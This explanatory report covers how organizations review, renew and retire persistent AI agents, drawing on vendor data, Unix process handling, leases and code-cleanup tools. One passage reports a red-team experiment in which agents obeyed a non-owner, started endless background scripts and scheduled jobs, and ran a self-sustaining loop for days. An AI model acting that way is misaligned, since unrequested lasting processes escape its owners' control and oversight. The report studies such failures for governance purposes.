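# Reviewing, Renewing and Retiring Long-Running AI Agents in Organizations

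## What a persistent agent is and what keeps it running

A persistent agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, such as an email account or a database, and that keeps acting, or can start again, without a new human request each time. Organizations use such agents for recurring work like sorting support requests, compiling weekly figures and reconciling accounts. Somebody sets the agent up once, gives it access to the systems it needs and tells it when to run. The agent saves labor because it needs no further requests, but for the same reason it can still be running a year later without anyone having decided that it should be. Laws, budget lines and server processes also continue by default, and the people who manage them have long experimented with end dates, periodic reviews and forced renewals.

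### How it differs from a chat session and from a script

In a chat session, a person types a request, a language model answers, and nothing more happens until the person types again. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a stateless agent "answers your question and disappears", while a long-running one accumulates context about the work and the people it works for.

A persistent agent is more like the scheduled nightly jobs that companies have used for decades, which also run without a request, except that the agent chooses the steps itself. For example, an analyst in a company's accounts department builds an agent in March to reconcile supplier invoices. Every night at two, it reads the day's invoices from a mailbox, compares each one with the purchase order in the accounting system, and places those that match in the payment queue, which goes to the bank in the morning. When an invoice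 doesn't match, the agent emails the supplier or a colleague.

Suppose a supplier bills $4,180 against an order for $4,000. A script flags the difference because a programmer wrote that rule, but the agent can open the email thread, find the supplier's note about a freight surcharge and treat the invoice as correct, even though nobody wrote a rule about freight. That flexibility is the reason to use a model. It also means the analyst's instructions from March do not determine what the agent will do in November, when it meets cases she never thought of.

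*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an always-on agent as one whose behavior depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. A system qualifies if it keeps an identity across restarts, maintains lasting information of its own, and can use that information in later actions. Vendors and researchers both use the label "always-on", but the survey rejects its literal meaning of a program that never stops. An agent that runs once a day can therefore qualify, while one that runs without pause is excluded if it wipes everything between requests.

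For the question of who stops an agent, memory matters somewhat less than this definition implies, and the ability to start again matters more. An invoice agent that started every night from the same saved instructions, with no memory of the night before, would have the same access to the payment queue and be just as easy to forget. Ding and colleagues come close to this view when they treat a stored trigger condition as a kind of state. They add that any agent whose state has real consequences should be able to record what information it had, when it had it and why it acted.

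### What persistent agents do at work in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that the company's own accounting team built for the month-end close. It prepares journal entries, balance sheet reconciliations and variance analyses, and it generates workpapers so that people can review the result. OpenAI gives no error rate but reports that the agent finishes in minutes. Other agents in the announcement pull data and write a metrics report every Friday, or research vendors for signs of sanctions exposure and financial trouble.

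OpenAI followed in September with dots, personal agents rather than shared team tools. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user closes the chat. By December 2, OpenAI had extended dots to its Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which describes them as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities". An employee of an Enterprise customer may therefore have access to a persistent agent before anyone at the company has thought about how to retire such agents.

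Anthropic sells a comparable feature to programmers. A scheduled task (until recently called a routine) in Claude Code, its coding agent, is a saved prompt with code repositories and connectors, which are links to outside services such as Slack. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* also points developers who build their own agents on its platform to scheduled deployments, which do the same job. Perplexity has "teammates", which Moon (2026) covered in November in *Perplexity's 'teammates' are the company's AI agents for daily work tasks*. An October list from the aggregator ClawBeat, *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), adds Google's Gemini Spark, Amazon Quick and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot.

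Falling cost explains part of this. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) attributes this to both better judgment in recent models and cheaper long tasks. It reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one long coding benchmark, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Lower costs also make it less likely that someone reviewing the bills will notice a forgotten agent.

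### What starts an agent and keeps it going

A persistent agent sits idle most of the time. In Anthropic's account, an event arrives and the agent does a stretch of work called a run, saves information about what happened, and goes idle again. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who host agents on its network, describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". On Cloudflare, stored data and schedules survive a restart, but variables in working memory do not. Killing the process therefore leaves intact the data and schedules the agent needs to start again.

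Six things commonly start an agent's work or carry it forward:

- A schedule starts a run at a set time, such as every night at two.
- A webhook is an automatic message that one system sends to a web address when something happens, for example when an invoice arrives.
- A queued task is a piece of work on a stored list, waiting for its turn.
- A delegated sub-agent is a second agent to which the first hands part of the job.
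- Saved memory is information that the agent writes in one run and reads in a later one.
- A stored credential is a key, token or account that lets the agent use another system.

A trigger is whatever starts an agent's next run, and one agent can have several. A task in Anthropic's Claude Code can combine a schedule, events in a code repository and calls from other software, so a single review task can run nightly, after each deployment and on every proposed code change. Anyone who holds the task's token can start it with a web request. If the invoice agent had both a nightly schedule and a webhook from the mailbox, removing the schedule would end the two o'clock runs, but the agent would still run whenever a supplier sent an invoice.

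Anthropic warns that if each source of events calls the agent directly, two events can start competing runs and a crash can lose an event. It recommends a more reliable design, in which events go into an inbox, a lasting queue usually kept in a database table, and a background program picks them up from there. But work in the inbox can remain after someone decides to stop the agent. If twenty invoices arrive on Monday and the agent is stopped before handling them, they are still there on Tuesday for whatever program reads the inbox next.

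An agent can also divide its work among sub-agents. Cloudflare recommends them when one parent agent coordinates many long-lived children, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists memory and the coordination of several agents among its public beta features. The invoice agent might assign each large supplier to a sub-agent with its own notes and pending questions. Someone who knows only about the parent would then underestimate how much is running.

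Memory can more subtly keep an agent acting on outdated information. If the agent once noted that a certain supplier's freight surcharges are fine, it may keep accepting them after the contract that allowed them has ended. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the system retrieves it more strongly. They also found much less research on forgetting (66 of the 435 works) and on rolling back the effects of a bad record (27) than on retrieving stored state (269) or writing it (200).

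Credentials carry the most risk, because they let an agent act on an outdated instruction, for example by making a payment. A Claude Code scheduled task belongs to one person's account, and what it does through connected services appears under that person's name. The task also receives all of that person's connectors unless she removes some. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder either has each user log in with their own account or gives the agent a shared connection. For shared connections, OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to no individual. That is sound advice about access, since a shared connection through a personal account lets colleagues act as the builder. But when an employee leaves and the company closes her accounts, an agent that depends on them usually breaks, which is a crude way of stopping it. An agent that uses a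 service account isn't stopped this way, so somebody has to decide when to stop it.

### The invoice agent from creation to retirement

In March the analyst writes the instructions, connects the mailbox, the accounting system and the payment queue, and asks her manager to approve the agent. The agent's purpose, owner and expiry are easy to settle at this point and harder later. The owner, which some platforms call the "sponsor", is the named person who answers for the agent and can decide to stop it. The expiry is the date on which permission to run ends unless someone or something extends it. The manager names the analyst as owner and sets the expiry to March 31 of the following year.

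In June the analyst tires of confirming small payments and lets the agent queue anything under $500 without asking. OpenAI's workspace agents allow this kind of change. By default they ask for confirmation before altering data in another app, but for some apps the builder can set these actions to "never ask". Around the same time, a newer model replaces the one the manager saw in the demonstration. He approved an agent that asked before each payment and ran on a different model, so his approval is now stale. Someone ought to decide whether it still holds when the change happens, rather than wait nine months for the expiry date.

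In September the analyst moves to another department, and her invoice agent runs that night as usual. Anthropic's documentation does not list a change of job among the things that halt a scheduled task in Claude Code, which include the owner's off switch, an organization-wide switch, a paused subscription and 72 hours without a working connection to GitHub, the service that holds the code. OpenAI lets an owner transfer a workspace agent to somebody else, which solves the problem if the analyst remembers to do it. Otherwise the agent can become orphaned, meaning that it can still act but has no owner able and obliged to answer for it. Her successor should either accept the agent by name or have it stopped.

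Colleagues may go on releasing the agent's payments every morning without considering whether the agent should keep running. They are judging only individual payments, though their approvals can look like supervision of the agent. Under a related rule for Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the saved prompt that starts a run cannot count as approval for actions during the run, because no live user sends it.

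A renewal is any extension past the expiry date (March 31 for the invoice agent), including an automatic one that nobody considered. A reauthorization is a renewal that an accountable person decides on after a review. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a design that illustrates the difference. The owner signs a "standing delegation", which fixes the agent's identity, the most it may do, how often it runs and a hard expiry. The delegation cannot itself be used to move money or send email. Before each run, the system uses it to issue a new short-lived credential with narrower limits. The invoice agent would receive a new credential every night, about 365 a year, without anyone considering them. When the delegation expired, the owner would have to sign again or the agent would stop receiving credentials.

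The same design fetches the owner's latest rules before every run, so a lower payment limit would take effect that night with no further approval. This keeps the agent in line with current policy, but only the signature on the expiry date shows that someone still wants the invoices reconciled this way. Kaul and colleagues have so far published the design and a test plan but no results, and they acknowledge that an agent with another route to the outside system bypasses the control entirely.

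Suppose the company has no such arrangement, and a default setting extends the invoice agent for another year. In May the accounts department adopts software that matches invoices by itself. The agent now has nothing left to match, but it still finishes without an error every night. Its run history would not show this. In Claude Code, for example, "succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure, whether or not the work got done. Monitoring systems often can't detect that an agent is no longer needed, so a person has to notice and decide what to do with the agent.

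The last decision is to decommission the agent, which means retiring it permanently. Decommissioning covers the agent's triggers, credentials, delegated work and stored data. Pausing does much less, since a paused task in Claude Code keeps its configuration and resumes when someone turns it back on. Even deleting the agent on its own platform may leave its account in the accounting system active and the previous night's payments still queued.

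## Orphaned and dormant agents, and how common they are

The invoice agent became orphaned in September if nobody took it over from the analyst. Its approval had already gone stale in June. An approval goes stale when the agent's purpose, model, tools or permissions later change. A dormant agent is enabled and keeps its access but has not run for a stated period. The invoice agent ran every night, so it was never dormant.

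Orphaned agents, dormant agents and agents with stale approvals might all be called forgotten, but each condition needs its own evidence. To find an orphaned agent, somebody has to question the listed owner. The run history shows whether an agent is dormant. Reviewers can find a stale approval only by comparing what the manager approved with what the agent can do now.

### Three hard cases

An agent that prepares a quarterly tax filing runs about once every 91 days. If a company counts agents as dormant after 60 days without a run, this one will be listed as dormant about a third of the time, even though it is working as intended. The company would do better to tie the limit to each agent's schedule and count an agent as dormant after, say, two missed runs. Agents that wait for an event have no schedule. One that handles product recalls might properly sit idle for three years, and only its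 owner can judge whether the company still needs it.

Suppose a company's records name a sales manager as the owner of a reporting agent because an administrator transferred a departed colleague's assets to her. If she has never heard of the agent, it is orphaned, since she cannot answer for something she doesn't know exists. It is also orphaned if she knows about it but lacks the rights to switch it off. A sensible check is to ask the listed owner to explain what the agent is for and show that they can stop it.

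*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction, takes this problem to an extreme. Its agents run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can switch off, and each must have a verified human owner. One agent invents an owner, using gray-market identity credentials and hired people who pass the biometric checks. The paperwork is perfect, but one character complains of being unable to arrange a meeting with the owner.

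Even an agent that is neither orphaned nor dormant has a stale approval if its tools have doubled since it was approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "tool-set drift". For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments, although nobody has deployed new code. The paper recommends a fresh approval or new limits whenever an agent gains a tool, a tool's format changes or the agent starts delegating to sub-agents. Strictly, even one extra read-only tool makes the approval stale, but a single new payment tool changes the manager's decision more than ten tools that only look things up.

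### How an agent loses its owner

The simplest way for an agent to become orphaned is for its owner to leave the company. Mousicos (2026), in *The Risks When An AI Leader Leaves a Company*, warns that whole workflows can then go unmanaged, with colleagues unsure how they work. She cites a Microsoft report in which the most advanced users made up 16% of the AI users surveyed, and expects most small businesses to have only one or two such users. A single resignation could therefore orphan many agents. A vendor's study described in The Hacker News' *Agent AI is coming are you ready* (2026) found that 40% of all accounts in enterprise environments remained after their authorized user was gone. That figure covers accounts of every kind, so the share among agents could be higher or lower.

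A reorganization is easier to miss, because the owner still works at the company and her accounts stay open. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that corporate identity systems follow people as they join, move and leave, but agents have no such life cycle. When the analyst changed departments, the company might have updated her permissions without anyone asking what she had built.

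Cancelled projects also leave agents behind. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) describes a team that builds an agent for one project and then moves on, while the agent keeps its permissions and keys. Everyone on the team may still work at the company, but nobody is responsible for the agent. According to ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail*, the research firm Gartner expects governance failures to lead four in ten organizations to demote or decommission autonomous agents over the next year. This could create more orphaned agents if companies cancel the work without revoking the agents' credentials.

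An agent that runs under a shared account may lack a clear owner from the first day. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 43% of organizations ran agents under a shared or generic service account, 31% let them operate under a person's identity, and 36% gave each agent its own identity. The answers overlap because many organizations do more than one of these. If six people can use an account called "finance-automation", its log may not show which of them set up the agent, and each may assume that another is looking after it. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the security vendor Token Security, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026) that ownership can be less clear than with older service accounts because business users often create the agents themselves.

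### What a rule of succession has to settle

A company can prevent much of this by deciding in advance who becomes the next owner. For example, when an owner leaves or changes jobs, her manager might become the owner that day. The manager would then have 14 days to find a successor who accepts the agent in writing, and would have to decommission it if no one did.

Such a rule works only if someone reports the event that triggers it. Personnel records usually capture a resignation, but they won't show that an owner has stopped paying attention. Hu and Fangting's fictional standard has a similar weakness, because it passes an agent to a named heir once a registry confirms the owner's death. Attackers forge death certificates to steal agents, or suppress genuine ones so that agents keep running under a dead owner's name. An accounts department is unlikely to see forged resignations, but if nobody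 reports an owner's transfer, the agent can likewise keep running under that person's name.

The rule also needs a last resort. In the fictional standard, if the heir doesn't claim the agent within a limited time, verified humans vote on a steward, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a governed commons. A company can instead pass ownership up its hierarchy, from the manager to the head of department. Collective ownership would be a weak last resort, because an owner has to be a named person who can decide to stop the agent. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token sprawl in the age of AI* advises requiring an owning team for every token and service account, which solves only part of the problem for the same reason. A team outlasts any one member, but everyone on it can leave the decision to someone else. The company could name both the team and whoever on it holds a particular post.

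A successor also needs the rights to switch the invoice agent off and enough information to answer for it, including the June change that let it queue small payments without being asked. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry that lists each AI identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, access, connected systems and next review date. A transfer of ownership would require updating the registry. The company must still decide whether the agent keeps running during the 14 days, based on how much harm an interruption would do.

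### Why an unregistered agent escapes every review

Reviewers usually work from a list, so an agent missing from it gets no expiry date, review or successor. Oswal and Cadeddu write that agents are "discovered, not provisioned", because anyone who can call an API, the interface through which one program uses another, can create one. Identity and policy checks also miss agents set up outside their systems, because an identity check works only on an agent that presents its credentials and a policy check works only on an agent that submits its actions for approval.

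Employees build many agents, often with their employers' encouragement. In a September survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, a directory of business service firms, 64% had tried to build an agent and 95% of those had succeeded, or about six in ten of all respondents (Tilo, 2026, *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*). Among the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data. Most used agents for writing and editing, so many of these agents are probably not persistent. Banning them could make matters worse. Shiva Varma, a Gartner analyst quoted by ITPro, warns that over-restricting simple agents "drives shadow development", in which employees build agents without telling the IT department.

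Oswal and Cadeddu propose finding unregistered agents by comparing sources that should agree, such as the code that creates agents, the programs that are running and the credentials the company has issued. A running program that holds a credential but appears in no code deserves a closer look, but an agent that exists only in code and never runs is no concern. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, a vendor that has built this comparison as a software library but not yet put it into its running system, and they report no measured results.

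A search for credentials that belong to agents would miss agents that use a person's identity. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* describes "local agents", which run on an employee's computer with the employee's credentials, so other systems record their actions as the employee's. They made up 68.6% of the agents in the company's customer environments. Most of them start when a person types a request, which makes them less likely to persist unnoticed.

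### What the measurements count

Arrakis Security, another vendor, analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' live business systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the results in October. Token Security has published figures on its own customers, without a sample size. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), from the industry nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance, uses survey answers rather than data from systems. According to the nonprofit's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 418 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in January.

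| Source | Denominator | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pogorelec | Enabled agents at Arrakis customers | 76% had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days |
| Pogorelec | Dormant agents at Arrakis customers | About a quarter would start on an unsigned web request from outside |
| Pogorelec | All agents examined at Arrakis customers | 22.9% had an unsecured trigger, and 19% used keys or tokens that never expire |
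| Token Security | "Agentic chatbots" at its customers | 65.4% had never been used since creation but kept their access |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Survey respondents | 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once |

An unsecured trigger accepts requests that the agent cannot verify. In some cases, anyone who knows the web address can start a run, and the agent then acts with whatever credentials it still holds. If 76% of enabled agents are dormant and a quarter of those accept unsigned requests, then nearly one in five enabled agents is both dormant and open to outsiders.

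Infrequent schedules explain only part of the inactivity. Pogorelec notes that some agents run weekly, monthly or quarterly. But even if every agent in the sample ran once a quarter, on evenly spread dates, only about a third would have gone 60 days without a run, and none would have gone 180. The 44% figure is therefore the better evidence of disuse, though it could include annual jobs and agents that wait for rare events. Since 180 days is longer than the 12 weeks of the analysis, Arrakis must also have used earlier run histories, and gaps in those could make an agent look idle when it wasn't.

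Arrakis and Token Security both sell security products for AI agents, and Token Security paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write its questionnaire. The numbers may still be accurate, but vendors choose which thresholds and findings to publish, and their customers are not a random sample of companies. A company might buy such a product because its agents are out of control or because it is unusually careful, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Pooling agents across customers can also mislead, because one customer with two thousand abandoned experiments would raise the percentage for the whole sample.

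Token Security's 65.4% mostly describes software other than persistent agents. Its agentic chatbots, such as custom versions of ChatGPT with access to company data, start when a user types a prompt, so many are not persistent. The figure is also not adjusted for age, so a chatbot created last week that nobody has tried yet counts the same as one abandoned a year ago. The company's "production agents", which start on schedules, webhooks and queued messages, are the closest to persistent agents, but the company gives no dormancy rate for them.

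The Alliance's 82% is a share of respondents, not the share of agents that companies were unaware of. Simko, who writes for Token Security, explains that an unknown agent was one created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams, so someone else in the company may well have known about it and owned it. He contrasts the 82% with the 68% who believed they had strong visibility into their agents. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, but the two answers do not necessarily conflict, because a company that searches well will find more unknown agents.

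The survey's figures on retirement are harder to dismiss. While 68% of respondents reported reviewing permissions, only 21% had a formal decommissioning process, and only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents. At least 47% therefore review permissions but have no formal decommissioning process.

None of these studies counted orphaned agents or stale approvals. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that nobody cleans up after an unused agent because "in most companies nobody owns it", but a run history cannot show who owns an agent. A dormant agent poses little danger if it has no outside trigger and no working credentials. In the Alliance's survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an AI agent in the past year, but that figure covers agents of every kind.

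### Agents that leave work running

An agent can also leave behind a process that continues without it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documented this in a two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of live agents. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, each on its own virtual machine. They had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted use of the machine's command line, and they talked with people on the chat service Discord. They could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so an approval could become outdated without any person changing anything.

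The team became interested in endless loops after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and an owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then made four attempts to cause a real loop.

Two of these soon stopped. A researcher told an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the other case, a conversation between Ash and another agent, Flux, became confused when Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin. The conversation ended without intervention after about six minutes.

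In a variation on the file task, a researcher who was not Ash's owner told it to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a condition for ending. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash listed the problems, including that the processes would be hard to kill later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

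In the remaining attempt, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that vendors count to bill for models. They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

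The researchers were trying to provoke loops in agents with few restrictions, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this happens at work. They also found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start because of software bugs, and that the agents rarely acted without explicit instructions. In Clutch's survey, 31% of employees said that an agent had got stuck in a loop, though it is unclear from Tilo's article whether that means 31% of all builders or only of those who had problems. Many of those loops may have ended as soon as the user closed the program.

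Scheduled check-ins and leftover processes make the test for dormancy less reliable. By default, OpenClaw starts each agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. An agent that nobody has used for a year would still show a recent run and never count as dormant. If the owner turned these check-ins off, the agent could count as dormant while its scripts kept rewriting a file. Even if Ash's owner had reviewed every instruction she had given, she might have found no reason to look for the scripts, because somebody else had asked for them.

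## How software operations handles orphaned processes

Ash's scripts kept running after the conversation that created them ended, and nobody needed their output. System administrators dealt with leftover programs like these long before AI agents existed. One program starts another and then ends, while the second keeps using memory, files and access rights even though nobody benefits. Engineers' remedies differ mainly in what counts as evidence that a program is still needed.

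### Orphans and zombies in Unix

In Unix-like operating systems such as Linux, a running program is a process, and the process that started it is its parent. If the parent exits first, the child becomes an orphan. It keeps running with the same permissions, and the system gives it a new parent, traditionally init, the first process to start when the machine boots. According to an engineer's account on jmmv.dev (2019), init runs a loop that clears away the records of adopted processes when they end. Init does not check whether anyone still needs the processes it adopts.

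A zombie is a process that has exited but whose record the system keeps until its parent collects it. The record includes how the process ended and what resources it used. The Linux manual page *wait(2)* warns that each zombie takes up a slot in a table of limited size, and that no new process can start once the table is full. A zombie is otherwise harmless, since it no longer runs any code.

A forgotten agent is more like an orphan process than a zombie, because it can still send email and make payments. The counterpart of a zombie would be a registry entry for an agent that someone has fully decommissioned. That entry might waste a reviewer's time, but it couldn't send email or make payments.

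Unix also shows that having an owner on record can mean little. The system immediately gives every orphan a new parent. The sales manager who inherited a reporting agent she had never heard of was in much the same position as init. An administrator also can't simply stop every process that init has adopted, because programmers often orphan processes on purpose, for example to keep a web server running after the person who started it logs out. The record of a process's parent doesn't distinguish such a service from a process orphaned by accident.

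### Ending a child along with its parent

A programmer can prevent some orphans by making a child process end when its parent does. On Linux, the child registers, soon after it starts, to receive a particular signal when its parent ends. If the programmer chooses the kill signal, which no process can ignore, the child ends too. For example, if a reporting program crashes after starting a file-conversion helper set up this way, the system stops the helper at once, and nobody has to look for it.

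This works only for direct children. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)*, a process's own children do not inherit the setting, so if the helper had started a second helper, that one would keep running as an orphan. The system also cancels the setting when the process changes its user identity or starts a program that has special privileges. If the parent ends before the child makes its request, the signal may never come.

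The same mechanism can also stop a process too early. On Linux, "parent" here means the thread that started the child, and a thread is only one strand of work inside a program. When that thread finishes, the child gets the signal even if the rest of the program is still running and waiting for the child's results.

Linked lifetimes suit a helper that has no purpose without its parent. They suit the invoice agent less well, because the analyst built it to work while she slept. If the company tied the agent to her login session, it would never run at two in the morning. Tying it to her employment instead would stop it when she resigned, but would have left it running in September, when she only changed departments.

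### Leases

A lease gives its holder a right for a short fixed time, and the holder loses that right unless it renews the lease. This requires no link between parent and child. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) largely introduced the idea to computing, through work on shared files at Stanford. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and the server had to get their approval before changing a file, so that nobody would keep using an outdated copy. A crashed workstation could not give approval, so the server might wait forever. With leases, the server had to wait only until the workstation's lease ran out.

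Gray and Cheriton suggest a lease term of 10 seconds. Suppose a workstation gets a lease on a file at 12:00:00. Eight seconds later it sends a renewal message, and the server extends the lease to 12:00:18. The workstation crashes at 12:00:09. At 12:00:10 a colleague tries to save a new version of the file, so the server sends the workstation an approval request but gets no reply. The server saves the new version when the lease expires at 12:00:18.

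In this example, the right lasted nine seconds after its holder crashed. At worst, the workstation crashes just after sending a renewal, and the right lasts for the full 10 seconds plus the time the message takes to reach the server. This limit holds even if nobody detects the crash. Many systems now send such messages at regular intervals, and engineers call them heartbeats.

A workstation may also lose its connection without crashing, in which case it must stop using its copy by itself. Gray and Cheriton therefore have the workstation count a slightly shorter term than the server does:

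t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease term at the server and t_c is the term at the workstation. The message takes m_prop to travel and m_proc to process at each end, and ε is an allowance for differences between the clocks. If travel and processing take 0.1 seconds in total and the allowance is 0.2 seconds, a 10-second lease lasts 9.7 seconds at the workstation. If the workstation's clock runs slower than the allowance covers, the workstation may still be using the old file when the server changes it.

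Access tokens can avoid this dependence on the holder. If the accounting system checks the expiry date whenever the invoice agent presents its token, the agent's own clock doesn't matter. The accounting system is then the enforcement point, because it refuses the expired permission.

Shorter terms reduce the time a right can outlive its holder, but they require more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model, N workstations that each read a file R times a second cause 2NR messages a second if they check with the server before every read. Leases reduce this to 2NR / (1 + R·t_c) messages a second, where t_c is the lease's effective term at the client in seconds. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second, so a 10-second term cuts these messages to about 10% of the original number. Total traffic at the server fell by 27%, to within 4.5% of its level under a permanent lease.

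A longer lease would therefore have saved very little. The measurements came from one machine recompiling one program, and Gray and Cheriton acknowledged that experience with leases in real operation was limited. Still, the same reasoning probably applies to agents' credentials. An agent that runs every night can collect a new token before each run with almost no overhead, so a token that lasts a year saves little and leaves a forgotten agent with access for up to a year.

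Gray and Cheriton compared leases with the Andrew file system, whose later version in effect gave workstations permanent leases on files and notified them when a file changed. If a notice couldn't get through, a workstation might use outdated data until it next checked with the server, which it did every ten minutes. Revoking an agent's credential can run into the same problem, because notice of the revocation has to reach every system that accepts the credential. An expiry date that those systems already have takes effect without any message.

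Gray and Cheriton's paper also contains an early example of renewal that doesn't show whether anyone needs the file. A workstation can renew a lease before anyone opens the file again, which avoids a short delay at the next read. But an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is reading. If it renews only when someone opens the file, each renewal is evidence of use, though the person has to wait slightly longer. For system files that many machines read and few people change, Gray and Cheriton had the server regularly extend everyone's leases at once. Those leases expire only when the server stops extending them so that the file can be changed.

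### Garbage collection by reachability and by use

Much of what engineers clean up never had a lease or an end date, so they have to search for things that nobody needs. Programmers call an automated search of this kind garbage collection, a term from memory management. There, a system starts from the data a program is using, follows every reference to other data, and frees whatever it cannot reach. Because an item can be reachable but unused, engineers can also check logs to see whether anything has used it.

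Google uses both kinds of evidence in Sensenmann, a system for deleting old code that Norman (2023) describes on the company's testing blog. Google's build system records which programs depend on which libraries, or shared pieces of code. If no program includes a library, Sensenmann proposes deleting it.

An engineer may start a program by hand even if no other code refers to it, so reachability can't determine whether to keep a program. Google therefore has its internal programs write a log entry whenever they run. In Norman's example, two programs share a library, and the second also has a library that only it uses. The first program is in active use, while the second last ran more than a year ago. Sensenmann keeps the first program and everything it depends on, including the shared library, and proposes deleting the second program and the library that only it uses.

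Tests complicate this, because Google's testing system runs them automatically whether or not anyone uses the code they check. If a test run counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code. Google therefore treats a library and its test as one unit, and keeps them only if a real program needs the library. When it isn't clear which library a test belongs to, Sensenmann sometimes has to pick the likely one by the similarity of their names.

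By April 2023, Sensenmann was submitting more than 1,000 deletion proposals a week and had removed nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google. Norman reports an estimate that it had saved tens of times its cost in maintenance. He doesn't say how many proposals the reviewers rejected or how often a deletion was a mistake. Some engineers disliked receiving automated proposals to delete their work, and feedback was more often negative than positive. Google keeps a list of exceptions for code that serves only as an example and programs that run where the logs can't record them.

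Meta built a similar system called SCARF. According to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023), it combines code analysis with evidence from running programs, then writes the proposed deletions itself. Meta also uses SCARF to manage the retirement of whole products, such as Moments, a photo-sharing app that ran from 2015 to 2019.

Netflix had to clean up rented cloud resources, which cost money for as long as they exist. Its engineers explained that people easily forget to remove the servers for an old version of an application, or a disk they no longer need. Dice's *Netflix Open-Sources ‘Janitor Monkey’ AWS Cleanup Tool* (2013) describes how the company's Janitor Monkey tool applied separate rules to each type of resource. For example, it marked a storage volume for deletion if no server had been attached to it for 30 days.

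The tool then emailed the owner and, by default, deleted the resource two days later. The owner could keep it by marking it as an exception, according to Computerworld's *Netflix open sources Janitor Monkey*. Janitor Monkey removed more than 5,000 resources in a year, though neither article reports how many Netflix had in total or whether anyone later missed them. An owner who was away for a week could easily have missed the warning. A later replacement checks again just before deletion, according to Netflix's *Swabbie* documentation, so a volume that someone has started using again during the notice period should survive.

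If nobody responds, Janitor Monkey deletes the resource, while Sensenmann's proposal to delete code waits for a reviewer. Janitor Monkey doesn't wait even though its deletions can be harder to undo, since engineers can restore deleted code from its history but may not be able to recover a deleted disk. The tools may differ because an unused disk adds to the bill every month, and a wrong deletion in Google's shared code could interrupt other people's work.

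### When renewal becomes automatic

A lease can limit how long a crashed machine keeps its access, but a healthy machine can keep renewing its lease while doing something useless. Website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right server, are an example. Many last 90 days or less, and a program on the server requests a new one before the old one expires. The issuer checks that the requester controls the web address.

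Suppose a company set up a website for a conference in 2022 and never took it down. The server can automatically renew its certificate every 60 days and pass the issuer's check each time, without anyone considering whether the company still wants the site. Each renewal shows only that the server works and still controls the address. Short-lived certificates remain worthwhile because they limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, and automatic renewal prevents outages when an administrator forgets.

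GitHub tries to infer whether people still want a scheduled job. A repository holds a project's code, and a workflow is a set of automated steps that GitHub runs for the project, such as a nightly test. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, the service turns off scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without repository activity. It doesn't delete them, and a maintainer can easily turn them back on.

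This rule avoids the problem Google had with tests, as long as a job's own runs don't count as activity. But a job can be useful even if nobody edits the code around it. For instance, a workflow that publishes a page from outside data every night might need no changes for years.

A repository on git.noratrieb.dev contains such a workflow. According to a comment in the code, the maintainers seldom make changes, so GitHub would disable the schedule after 60 days. They had found that calling GitHub's "enable" function resets the count even when the workflow is still enabled. They therefore added a step that makes this call, copied from a repository of the Rust programming language project, so the workflow now keeps its own schedule active.

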